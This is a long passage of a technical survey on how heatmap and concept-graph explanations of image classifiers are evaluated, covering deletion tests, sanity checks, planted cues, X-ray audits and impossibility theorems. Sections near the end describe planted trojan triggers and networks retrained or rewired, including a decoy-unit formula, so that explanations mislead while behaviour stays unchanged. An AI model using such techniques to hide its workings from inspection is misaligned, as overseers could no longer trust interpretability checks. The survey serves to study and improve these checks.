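In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the images and retrained the network, so that it could learn to treat the replacement value as uninformative. If accuracy then fell sharply, the missing pixels had carried information that the network couldn't get from the remaining ones. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

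Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because retraining changes what the test measures. If the original network recognises cars by their wheels, a perfect heatmap highlights the wheels. But a new network trained on images without the wheels may recognise cars just as well by their windscreens, so the heatmap gets a poor score. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, for example when the hole is shaped like a bird. ROAR can measure how much information the remaining pixels contain, but it is the wrong test for claims about how a particular network works.

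Gevaert and colleagues kept the original network and removed at most 15% of the pixels. This limits the damage to the picture but leaves most of the ranking untested.

Tests that insert or delete concepts have the same problem. C-Insertion starts from an activation in which every concept is zero, which real photographs may never produce. Fel and colleagues measured how close complete reconstructions were to real activations, but that doesn't show whether reconstructions with some concepts deleted are also close.

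### What to put in the gap

Every replacement has a drawback. Gevaert and colleagues point out that the average colour hardly changes a pixel that was already close to it, that random noise adds sharp detail, and that blurring may leave some of the information in place. An inpainted background, as in Vi-CD, looks natural but keeps whatever clues surround the object. Values from another picture are realistic but add evidence from that picture.

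Poolpol and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They replaced patches with extreme black or white values outside the range of the data, or with the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation and so needs no replacement value. The table gives deletion areas for some of the methods they tested, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout adds class gradients to Attention Rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

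| Replacement | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When the tests black out patches, a random order does about as well as any heatmap, probably because black patches disrupt the network wherever they are. Every heatmap clearly beats the random order when the tests use attention masking instead.

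The researchers conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because the same two methods lead in every row and their confidence intervals overlap. The study also used only 116 test scans and a classifier that was right 57% of the time.

Grad-CAM's lead depended heavily on which class it explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all the classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. So when only one of two methods can target a class, comparing their scores measures the effect of targeting as well as the quality of the explanations.

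Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that performance trends stayed the same when they replaced pixels with blur, noise and other alternatives instead of black. Large differences between methods may well remain when the replacement changes, but a lead of 0.01 deserves little confidence.

### Metrics that choose different winners

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues found that metrics meant to measure the accuracy of heatmaps often gave conflicting results. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the scores depended greatly on the value used to replace removed pixels and on whether pixels were removed from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, and again found that the metrics seemed to measure different properties. Results from one dataset didn't always hold for another.

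In the ImageNet results reported by *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the two tests favor different methods. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, against 0.28 for both layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Those two had the best deletion score, 0.014, against 0.044 for RISE. XRAI, another heatmap method, beat both of them on insertion with 0.40 but did much worse on deletion, with 0.086. As the car detectors above show, the tests can disagree without either being in error, because a ranking can place one sufficient set of pixels early and miss the alternatives.

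Elisha and colleagues argue that the usual tests also ignore what the user wants to know. A user may ask why a classifier labeled a picture a sports car, why it chose sports car rather than convertible, or why it labeled the picture a car at all. Elisha and colleagues say these questions differ in reference frame (one class alone or in contrast to another) and granularity (a single class or a group of classes).

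An ordinary deletion test can miss whether a region favours one class over another. For example, a classifier might give a picture probabilities of 0.6 for "sports car" and 0.3 for "convertible". Covering the roof changes them to 0.7 and 0.1, and covering the wheels changes them to 0.2 and 0.1. A deletion test for "convertible" gives the same result for both regions, because its probability falls to 0.1 either way. But only the roof favours "convertible" over "sports car", since covering it widens the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.6, while covering the wheels narrows it to 0.1. One of the paper's four new metrics tracks this gap as pixels are removed. The others make the same kind of comparison between groups, or between a class and the rest of its group.

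Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks and three datasets, counting Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) as two methods, one for convolutional networks and one for transformers. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, integrated gradients scored better than SHAP on ordinary deletion (18.45 against 20.29, lower is better) but worse on all four new metrics, including the contrastive one (13.48 against 15.91, higher is better). They had to adapt some methods to the new questions, so the adaptations may explain part of the reversal.

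IIA ranked first on all four new metrics but third on an older contrastive metric called CDROP. The researchers take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but three of them had helped develop IIA, and a metric isn't wrong just because a favoured method does badly on it. An independent check would use a classifier whose distinguishing features are already known.

### When the method and the test share a baseline

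Integrated gradients with a black baseline image assign zero attribution to pixels that are already black. Deleting those pixels by painting them black leaves the image unchanged, so the test appears to confirm the score. A classifier could rely heavily on a woodpecker's black eye, and neither the attribution nor the deletion test would show it.

The three-pixel classifier from the beginning makes the problem measurable. Its logit is 3A − 2B + 5C + 3, and the picture is A = 4, B = 1, C = 0. With a black baseline, integrated gradients rank the pixels A, C, B. With a white baseline, they rank them B, A, C. The table shows the deletion area for each order when the removed pixels become black or white:

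| Ranking | Pixels become black | Pixels become white |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 3.3 | 50.0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 8.7 | 15.3 |

Each ranking scores best on the test that uses its own baseline. A researcher who tested with only one baseline would therefore choose the ranking that shares it, without learning anything about the network.

Several parts of Kim and colleagues' evidence have this weakness. They chose integrated gradients in 2024 because it had done well in Fel and colleagues' tests, where both the baseline and the deleted concepts were zero. When they then compared dictionaries, they used its scores to order the concepts and again set concepts to zero. In their 2026 paper, they also set concepts to zero in the comparison where integrated gradients did better than other attribution methods.

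Insertion and deletion tests sometimes cannot distinguish between attribution methods. Fel and colleagues proved that when only a linear layer remains between the concepts and the output, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and removing one concept at a time all rank concepts in the best possible order for C-Deletion and C-Insertion. This is because the methods and the tests all measure each concept's contribution relative to zero.

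RISE has a similar advantage for pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a pixel's RISE score is essentially the average prediction over randomly masked pictures in which that pixel is visible. RISE therefore scores pixels using much the same kind of picture that the deletion test uses. This may help explain why RISE did better on the wafer maps than the methods with access to the network's internals.

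The finding that integrated gradients did best in the interlayer test still holds. Saturation is a better explanation for why they beat gradient times input than the shared baseline, which can't explain it because gradient times input also estimates the effect of setting a concept to zero. If the car detector's output also includes 0.1 for a road, the gradient is zero for the wheel and the windscreen, so gradient times input ranks the road first. Integrated gradients give 0.5 to the wheel, 0.5 to the windscreen and 0.1 to the road, which is the best order for deletion.

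The finding needs narrower wording, though. Integrated gradients were the best of the tested methods at predicting what happens when concepts in a reconstructed activation are set to zero. That may differ from identifying the concepts that distinguish one picture from another. In the earlier zebra example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and deletion to zero would both give grass full credit, even if pictures of every other animal contained just as much grass. Replacing deleted concepts with their dataset averages would avoid this.

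Following the three-pixel table, researchers could separate the two explanations by calculating each attribution from a baseline of zero and from the average amount of each concept, then running both deletion tests on both rankings. If integrated gradients from zero still beat the other methods when deleted concepts take average values, or values from another picture, the advantage doesn't depend on the shared baseline. If each ranking does best only on the test that shares its baseline, the result reflects the choice of baseline more than the method. Trying several replacements matters because the usual baseline is often a convention. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), for example, also starts from a uniformly black image when it uses integrated gradients to trace a concept back to the pixels.

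### Stronger comparisons than a random order

Beating a random order is especially easy when most concepts are absent from the picture. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 concepts, 100 of them are present in a picture, and their contributions add up to an output of 1. Deleting all the concepts in random order gives an average deletion area of 0.5. Deleting the 100 present concepts first, in random order, gives about 0.005. That score looks nearly perfect, even though the ranking contains no information about which of the present concepts matter.

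The size of each concept's activation is therefore a better minimum standard, but Kim and colleagues' published interlayer tests don't include it. If integrated gradients did no better than activation size, there would be no reason to calculate them.

Measuring the effect of removing each concept by itself sets a harder standard. It takes one run per concept and involves no approximation, but it doesn't always give the best ranking. In the car detector with the road, removing the wheel or the windscreen alone has no effect, so ranking concepts this way puts the road first. The deletion area for this ranking is 0.85, compared with 0.58 for integrated gradients. Measuring the effects again after each removal, as Vi-CD does, would help.

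When there are few concepts, researchers can find the best order exactly. Ten concepts can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, but these pass through only 1,024 subsets, so 1,024 runs are enough to calculate every possible curve. Researchers can then compare a ranking's score with the random average and the best possible score. In the junco example, a random order averages 0.5 and the best order gives 0.325, so the ranking that put the body before the head, at 0.35, achieved 86% of the possible improvement over a random order. Twenty concepts would need about a million runs, but researchers could test only the ten with the largest activations in each of many pictures.

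### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

A circuit or concept graph makes a claim about a set of parts, and a ranking test checks that claim only indirectly. The set is sufficient if the output survives when everything else is removed. It is necessary if removing the set destroys the output. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any of its parts is removed. The two car detectors show that these properties don't imply one another:

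| Detector | Proposed set | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | Wheel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either part is enough | Wheel and windscreen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both parts are needed | Wheel | No | Yes | – |
| Both parts are needed | Wheel and windscreen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A study that tests only necessity or only sufficiency can therefore support a misleading circuit. Rajaram and colleagues tested necessity by disabling the sports car circuit. Anani and colleagues tested sufficiency by setting all channels outside a circuit to zero. Vi-CD searches for a small sufficient set, so it can omit the wheel from a detector that uses the wheel and another part.

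Insertion gives some evidence that the highest-ranked parts are sufficient, and deletion gives some evidence that they are necessary. Neither test shows that a set of parts is minimal. Gevaert and colleagues propose recording how many of the top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. This also detects cases in which another class overtakes the original one while the original's own output barely changes. But the number is the minimum only for that ranking. If removing the wheel and the windscreen is enough to change the class, an explanation that ranks the road between them gives a count of three instead of two.

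A direct test of whether a concept graph is sufficient would keep only the graph's concepts, in all layers at once, and check whether the network still predicts the class. The interlayer tests change one layer at a time, so a graph could pass each of them and still fail the direct test when losses accumulate across layers. A test of necessity would remove the graph's concepts and keep the rest.

### Scores that add up

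Completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline, is much easier to achieve. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that anyone can rescale a poor map until its total is right. In the three-pixel example, a flat map of 3.33 per pixel has the same total as integrated gradients from black, but it explains nothing. A concept graph's scores can likewise account for all of a reconstruction that has lost half of the original activation.

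Weiss Haddad and colleagues apply the requirement to parts of the picture as well. For a set of visible pixels m, they show the network only those pixels and compare its response r with the sum of their scores a_i:

$$\text{gap}(m) = r(m) - \sum_{i \in m} a_i$$

The response is the class probability for an image minus the probability of the same class for a black image. In one example, a picture of an owl and three partly covered versions all give a response of 0.8. If a map puts the whole 0.8 on the central stripe visible in all four, and zero elsewhere, the scores of the visible pixels add up to the response in every case. A flat map spreads the 0.8 evenly, so its visible scores add up to less than the response for each covered version. The method searches for scores that keep this difference small over many random masks.

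Often no set of scores can close every gap. The capped car detector responds with 1 to the wheel alone, 1 to the windscreen alone and 1 to both. Matching the first two responses requires a score of 1 for each part, but matching the third requires the two scores to add up to 1. Any pair of scores therefore leaves a gap, which is useful because it reveals an interaction that separate scores can't represent.

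## Do the methods give the right answer when it is known?

A poor score in a deletion test can mean the explanation is wrong or the test is unsuitable. Researchers often can't tell which, because they don't know how the network works. Some therefore set up cases where they already know what a correct explanation must contain, the simplest being a network that has learned nothing.

### Networks with random weights

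Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the standard version of this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so they argued that a heatmap is useful for debugging only if it changes when the weights change. The gradient of the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights. Their parameter-randomisation test compares two heatmaps of the same picture, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. The cascading version randomises the layers one by one, starting at the class output, until all of them are random. Another version randomises only one layer. A companion test uses a network trained on shuffled labels.

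*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names two methods whose heatmaps were found not to depend on the weights or the training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU from the output back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out the tiger cat's stripes, multiplies that map by Grad-CAM. Such heatmaps can look convincing because they trace the animal's outlines, but an edge detector with no access to the classifier would trace them too.

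Most other methods did better. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test, the heatmaps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. Randomizing the last layer alone brought their rank correlation with the original heatmaps close to zero.

The result also depends on the pictures. The three-pixel classifier has weights 3, −2 and 5. For the picture A = 4, B = 1, C = 0, multiplying each weight by its pixel gives scores of 12, −2 and 0. With random weights of −1, 4 and 2, the scores become −4, 4 and 0. C gets zero under any weights because it is black. In a photograph with a large black background, the two heatmaps would agree over most of the picture even if the scores for the bird changed greatly.

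*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed experimentally that the outcome of the test depends on the data, and proposed a modified version in which each picture contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another learns to name the shape, so a correct heatmap has to highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that this kind of check gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. The results show that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network altogether, but choosing between two separate objects is an easy task, and the method might still fail to pick out which part of a bird mattered.

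Passing the original test is weak evidence too, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless scores by some arbitrary formula would pass easily. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the cascading version to its own transformer, HiT, and reports that the heatmaps changed considerably.

### The dead salmon problem

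In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

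The paper collects such cases from earlier work. Heatmaps can stay plausible after randomisation, and sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which use interventions, have also produced explanations of random networks, so using interventions doesn't by itself prevent false findings.

The paper's own experiments are on language models, and they test probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In one such model, BERT, probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones beat guessing at every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

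The remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks as well. Let T be a number that measures how good the finding looks. The p-value is then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where T_obs is the value for the trained network and T_b the value for randomised network b. Suppose that a concept graph's strongest edge recurs in 45 of 50 house finches. Researchers randomise the network 20 times, build a new dictionary each time, and find an edge at least as consistent in two of the 20. The p-value is 3/21, or about 0.14, so the consistency may owe little to training. If none of the 20 reached 45, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

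Besides randomising every weight, researchers can randomise a single block, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. Each comparison tests something different, and several take no more compute than one run of the network.

Random filters still respond to edges and colours, though, so an explanation that finds an edge detector in a random network may be correct. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in BERT's input and remains after passing through random layers, so the interesting quantity is how much the trained network adds.

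The choice of T also matters. For attribution, the paper suggests setting T to the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. In the three-pixel classifier, integrated gradients from black equal the effects of blackening each pixel, whatever the weights are. The correlation is therefore 1 for the trained network and for every random one, so the p-value is 1 even though the explanation is flawless. With this T, the test can show that a finding depends on training, but a high p-value doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

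The paper also proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would then report how much the answer varies with the data and the random seed, and if several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. Many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. The paper gives this as its answer to critics who may say that better methods will solve the problem without the proposal. The answer is fair, and other experimental sciences already require most of what the paper proposes. The paper accepts that the proposal would not help with exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

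### Planting a cue in the pictures

Tests on random networks can expose false findings, but they can't show that a method finds something real. To test that, researchers plant a cue and check whether the explanation recovers it. Hinns and Martens used watermarks on images of zebras, and Zablocki and colleagues used rules about coloured objects.

FunnyBirds, which Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth published in 2023, is a benchmark of computer-generated birds. Its 50 invented species differ in their beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The researchers can render the same bird without its wings, with ordinary background in their place. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a part avoids much of the unfamiliarity that black squares cause in a deletion test. One test compares each part's attribution with the fall in the logit when that part is missing.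 Hesse and colleagues assessed 24 combinations of network and explanation method in this way.

Even in this benchmark, the definition of a species doesn't show which parts the network uses. If two species differ in both beak and tail, a network can tell them apart by either. Finding out which it uses requires removing the parts and measuring the effect, and the benchmark is useful mainly because the parts can be removed cleanly.

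A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues came closer to the situation of a user who doesn't know what is wrong. They trained networks that demonstrably relied on planted shortcuts and tested feature attribution, concept methods and methods that rank training examples. The explanations were ineffective at revealing a shortcut the user didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, like a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight the background, but it can't show that the blur mattered rather than the trees. Attribution also sometimes pointed to the shortcut in networks that didn't rely on it.

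Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, which are triggers that make a network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Their benchmark has 12 trojans of three types: small patches, changes of style and natural objects. Even under ideal conditions, with pictures that already contained the trigger, the 16 attribution methods they tested often failed to identify it. They also tested seven methods that synthesise pictures from the network and don't need an example of the trigger.

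These studies probably give attribution an easier task than real shortcuts would. A trojan has to control the output to work, whereas a natural shortcut may add a little evidence in many pictures. In Hinns and Martens' experiment, the watermark's rank didn't improve when only 10% of the zebra training pictures had it.

### Planting a mechanism in the network

Planting a cue determines what the network responds to but not how it computes the response. Two networks trained to detect a yellow rubber object might combine colour and material in different layers, and a concept graph could be correct for only one of them. Testing a mechanistic account requires a network whose mechanism is known, like the small one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand.

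*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an even smaller network. Its input is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is sufficient, as in the car detector, so a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both pass the usual test, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. But the network uses both units, so a circuit method can pass this test and still give the wrong answer. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0.

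For larger networks, the clearest examples process sequences of symbols instead of images. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a collection of transformers, each trained to implement a chosen circuit. The training also prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the true one.

The same approach should work for image classifiers. Researchers could train a network to contain the capped car detector described earlier, and check by intervention that it does. For a photograph of a complete car, a good concept graph would then have edges from both the wheel and the windscreen.

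### Networks altered to mislead

Researchers have also changed networks so that the explanations become misleading while the behaviour stays nearly the same. In 2019, Juyeon Heo, Sunghwan Joo and Taesup Moon retrained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with a term added to the training objective to reward misleading heatmaps. The networks stayed about as accurate, but plain gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different heatmaps across the whole validation set. In one variant, the heatmaps for two classes were swapped.

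For example, suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have equal values in real photographs. Then a classifier that computes x₁ and one that computes x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) give the same output for every real photograph. But the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (11, −10) for the second. A heatmap of the second gradient is accurate in a narrow sense, because changing x₂ alone would have a large effect. But x₁ and x₂ never differ in real photographs, so the heatmap is little help in understanding how the classifier handles those photographs.

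*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which small changes to a picture arbitrarily altered the heatmap without changing the model's output.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that feature visualisations have the same weakness. These are synthetic pictures that researchers optimise to activate a unit as strongly as possible. The trick is to give the network a way to recognise synthetic pictures. In a simplified version, k is 1 for a synthetic picture and 0 for a photograph, F is the unit's real response, D is a decoy response, and L is larger than either can be. The altered unit computes

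$$\mathrm{ReLU}(F - Lk) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D - L(1-k)\big)$$

For a photograph, this equals F, so the classifier works as before. For a synthetic picture, it equals D, so the visualisation shows whatever the decoy responds to. Testing the unit on photographs would reveal its real function, but the visualisation would not.

Most users don't face a saboteur, so these results mainly show what is possible. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that an unaltered network processes feature visualisations quite differently from photographs. Concept graphs have a related weakness, because integrated gradients scale the concepts down to zero and so pass through activations that photographs may never produce. Retraining could in principle change the graph's edges while hardly changing how the network classifies photographs.

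### Comparing heatmaps with a fixed template

Radiologists can provide another kind of known answer by marking where the disease is in medical images. In October 2026, press reports described an audit of chest X-ray heatmaps by researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. The four models they examined, MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, are vision-language models, not classifiers. According to a Russian-language article on the technology site iXBT, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), the audit compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and a further sample of patients with a collapsed lung.

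In typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than anatomical templates made from averaged data. A template shows where a disease usually is and ignores the patient's X-ray, so a heatmap that is no more accurate may contain nothing specific to that X-ray. In atypical cases, where the disease was not in its usual place, the locations given by MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did depend on the image.

The audit also included a study with two radiologists on 124 cases. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the marked regions, but the radiologists rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may find a broader heatmap more useful because the tissue around an abnormality helps show its extent. Removing diagnostic information made the localisation worse, so the principal investigator, Syed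 Faizan, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found a similar problem in MedGemma. On 637 X-rays, a smaller share of the model's attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes (3.7%) than inside boxes moved to one side (4.2%) or placed at random (4.8% and 5.2%). Two ordinary X-ray classifiers did clearly better than a shuffled control on every measure, so the result doesn't apply directly to classifiers.

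Classifier heatmaps often fail when the control is stricter. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with three boxes of the same size: one shifted, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the heatmap had to beat the best of the three. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, did so for two to four of seven findings in one dataset and for two of eight in another. Three radiologists did so for four to seven findings, so the test is hard but can be passed.

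Enlarged hearts show why the control is necessary. The heart is always in nearly the same place, so a fixed box achieved a perfect score. Excluding enlarged hearts lowered class activation mapping's average score from 0.49 to 0.42. The method's typical box was also 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's. Even if such a box contains the whole marked region, the overlap divided by the total area covered can't exceed 1/5.9, or about 0.17.

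*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used a simpler measure, the share of findings for which the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the region that radiologists had marked:

| Dataset | Findings | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, same hospital as the training data | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| CheXpert | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
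| VinDr-CXR | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

On 520 of the CheXpert findings, radiologists asked to mark the most representative point hit the region 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Some of the transformer's lower score may come from Grad-CAM itself, which did no better than a random order on the small transformer that Jia and colleagues tested.

When DenseNet-121 flagged a disease on CheXpert, its heatmap hit the marked region 68.7% of the time, more often than usual, as one would expect if its correct answers depended on the disease itself. For the transformer, the rate fell to 15.1%.

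All these scores are limited because radiologists know where the disease is but not what the classifier used. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs from the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. A correct heatmap would highlight the drain and score poorly, while a template marking the usual site of the disease would score well.

Qiu's results show that the two kinds of accuracy can diverge. Qiu's method, PACE, combines the classifier's heatmap with a map of how unusual each patch is, which comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. In an exploratory comparison at matched box sizes, PACE agreed better with the radiologists on a strict measure of overlap. But it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu covered patches and measured how the classifier's output changed. PACE might therefore be a reasonable choice for a hospital that wants to find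 the disease, but it is a poor choice for understanding the classifier.

### Which of these checks have concept graphs faced?

The tests described earlier for the published concept graphs all used ordinary trained networks, where nobody knows what the graph should look like. Their baselines were random directions, random orders and other attribution methods. None of the tests used a random network, a network with a planted mechanism or a network altered to mislead.

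Kim and colleagues' picture of a border collie comes closest to a case with a known answer, because the researchers knew that a small change to the pixels had made the network label it a sea slug. But the features of the dog's fur in the graph were probably present before the change too. Explaining the error correctly requires identifying what differs between the original picture and the altered one, which would require comparing the two graphs edge by edge.

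A ResNet50 with random weights would be an easy first test. Integrated gradients may well predict the effects of removing concepts in that network too. If so, steep deletion curves would show that the arithmetic works, but not that the graph describes anything the network learned. A planted watermark would test whether the dictionary's sparse sampling misses shortcuts. If it does, the graph would be wrong no matter how accurate its edges were.

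Researchers could adapt the X-ray audit's comparison by using an average graph in place of the anatomical template. They could average the edges over 49 pictures of house finches and use the result to predict what happens when they remove concepts from the fiftieth. If the average graph predicts this as well as the picture's own graph does, the individual graph adds nothing beyond what is typical of the class. As with the X-rays, atypical pictures would be the most informative, such as one of a house finch with very little red.

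## Are there limits that no attribution method can escape?

Some questions about a classifier can't be answered reliably from its attribution scores, even when the scores contain no errors. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

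The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if the baseline is a set of pictures. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

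Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its current value, and sees only the attribution for that picture. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. The class must contain functions that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart within that range, and that consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

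Let the user's question be whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Write p_rise for the probability that the user's rule gives the right answer when the output rises, and p_fall for the same probability when it falls, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

In the paper's terms, specificity is at most 1 minus sensitivity. A rule that correctly identifies each rising output at least 90% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 90% of the time for some falling output. Flipping a coin reaches the same limit, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.5.

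The idea of the proof fits into a single pixel. Its brightness A is 4, the baseline is black (A = 0), and the user wants to know what happens between 3 and 5. The table gives four possible models, each of which follows straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | A = 0 | A = 3 | A = 4 | A = 5 | Attribution at A = 4 | Output between 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Rises |
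| Q | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Falls |
| R | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Stays the same |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Rises |

With one pixel, completeness fixes the score as the output at 4 minus the output at 0. P, Q and R therefore all score 4, although they behave differently around the picture. S scores 0, although it is identical to P between 3 and 5. The general proof likewise uses a function that has the behaviour in question near the picture but is altered between there and the baseline to give any chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to pictures with many pixels, because a function of one pixel gets the same score whether or not the picture has other pixels.

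So a positive score doesn't imply that brightening the pixel would raise the logit, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the pixel is irrelevant. The same applies to the edges in Kim and colleagues' concept graphs, which are also integrated gradients. A positive edge from "red" to "bird chest" doesn't guarantee that slightly more red would strengthen "bird chest".

Attribution can still answer some questions despite the theorem. In all four models, the score correctly gives the effect of turning the pixel black. The theorem does not cover that question, because the question's range includes the baseline. But when features interact, as in the capped car detector, scores can miss the effect of removal as well. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

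The theorem considers the worst case, and trained networks may never behave like Q or S, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on three standard sets of images (digits, clothing and everyday objects). They changed single pixels by up to 10% of the pixel's range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing, but so did the gradient and LIME. The theorem can't explain the gradient's failure. A more likely reason is that one pixel hardly affects the output, which sometimes didn't change at all when the researchers tried smaller changes. We can therefore learn little from the image results about concepts or parts of objects, which affect the output far more.

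Their results on tabular datasets, most of which had roughly ten features, fit the theorem better. On these datasets, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, while integrated gradients and SHAP mostly didn't.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% changes the model's output by more than 1%, and there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such dependencies with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

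### Scores from many pictures

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores for one picture, whereas a global account draws on scores from thousands. Bilodeau and colleagues don't settle whether the limit also applies to a collection of scores. Their definitions suggest that a collection can avoid it under further assumptions, but this argument is not a proof.

For the same four models, the attributions at A = 3, 4 and 5 are 3, 4 and 5 for P; 5, 4 and 3 for Q; 4, 4 and 4 for R; and −1, 0 and 1 for S. The user can tell from these which outputs rise, because completeness makes each set of scores add up to the output minus a constant. A thousand attributions contain at least as much information about changes in the output as a thousand direct measurements of it, but the direct measurements would take less computation.

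Neither kind of measurement shows what the output does between the measured points. If the output is 4 at both A = 4 and A = 5, it could still jump to 100 at A = 4.5. But if it can't change by more than 2 per unit of brightness, it must stay between 3 and 5 over that interval. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, such a limit isn't enough to make a single attribution reliable, so the user needs both the limit and the extra points.

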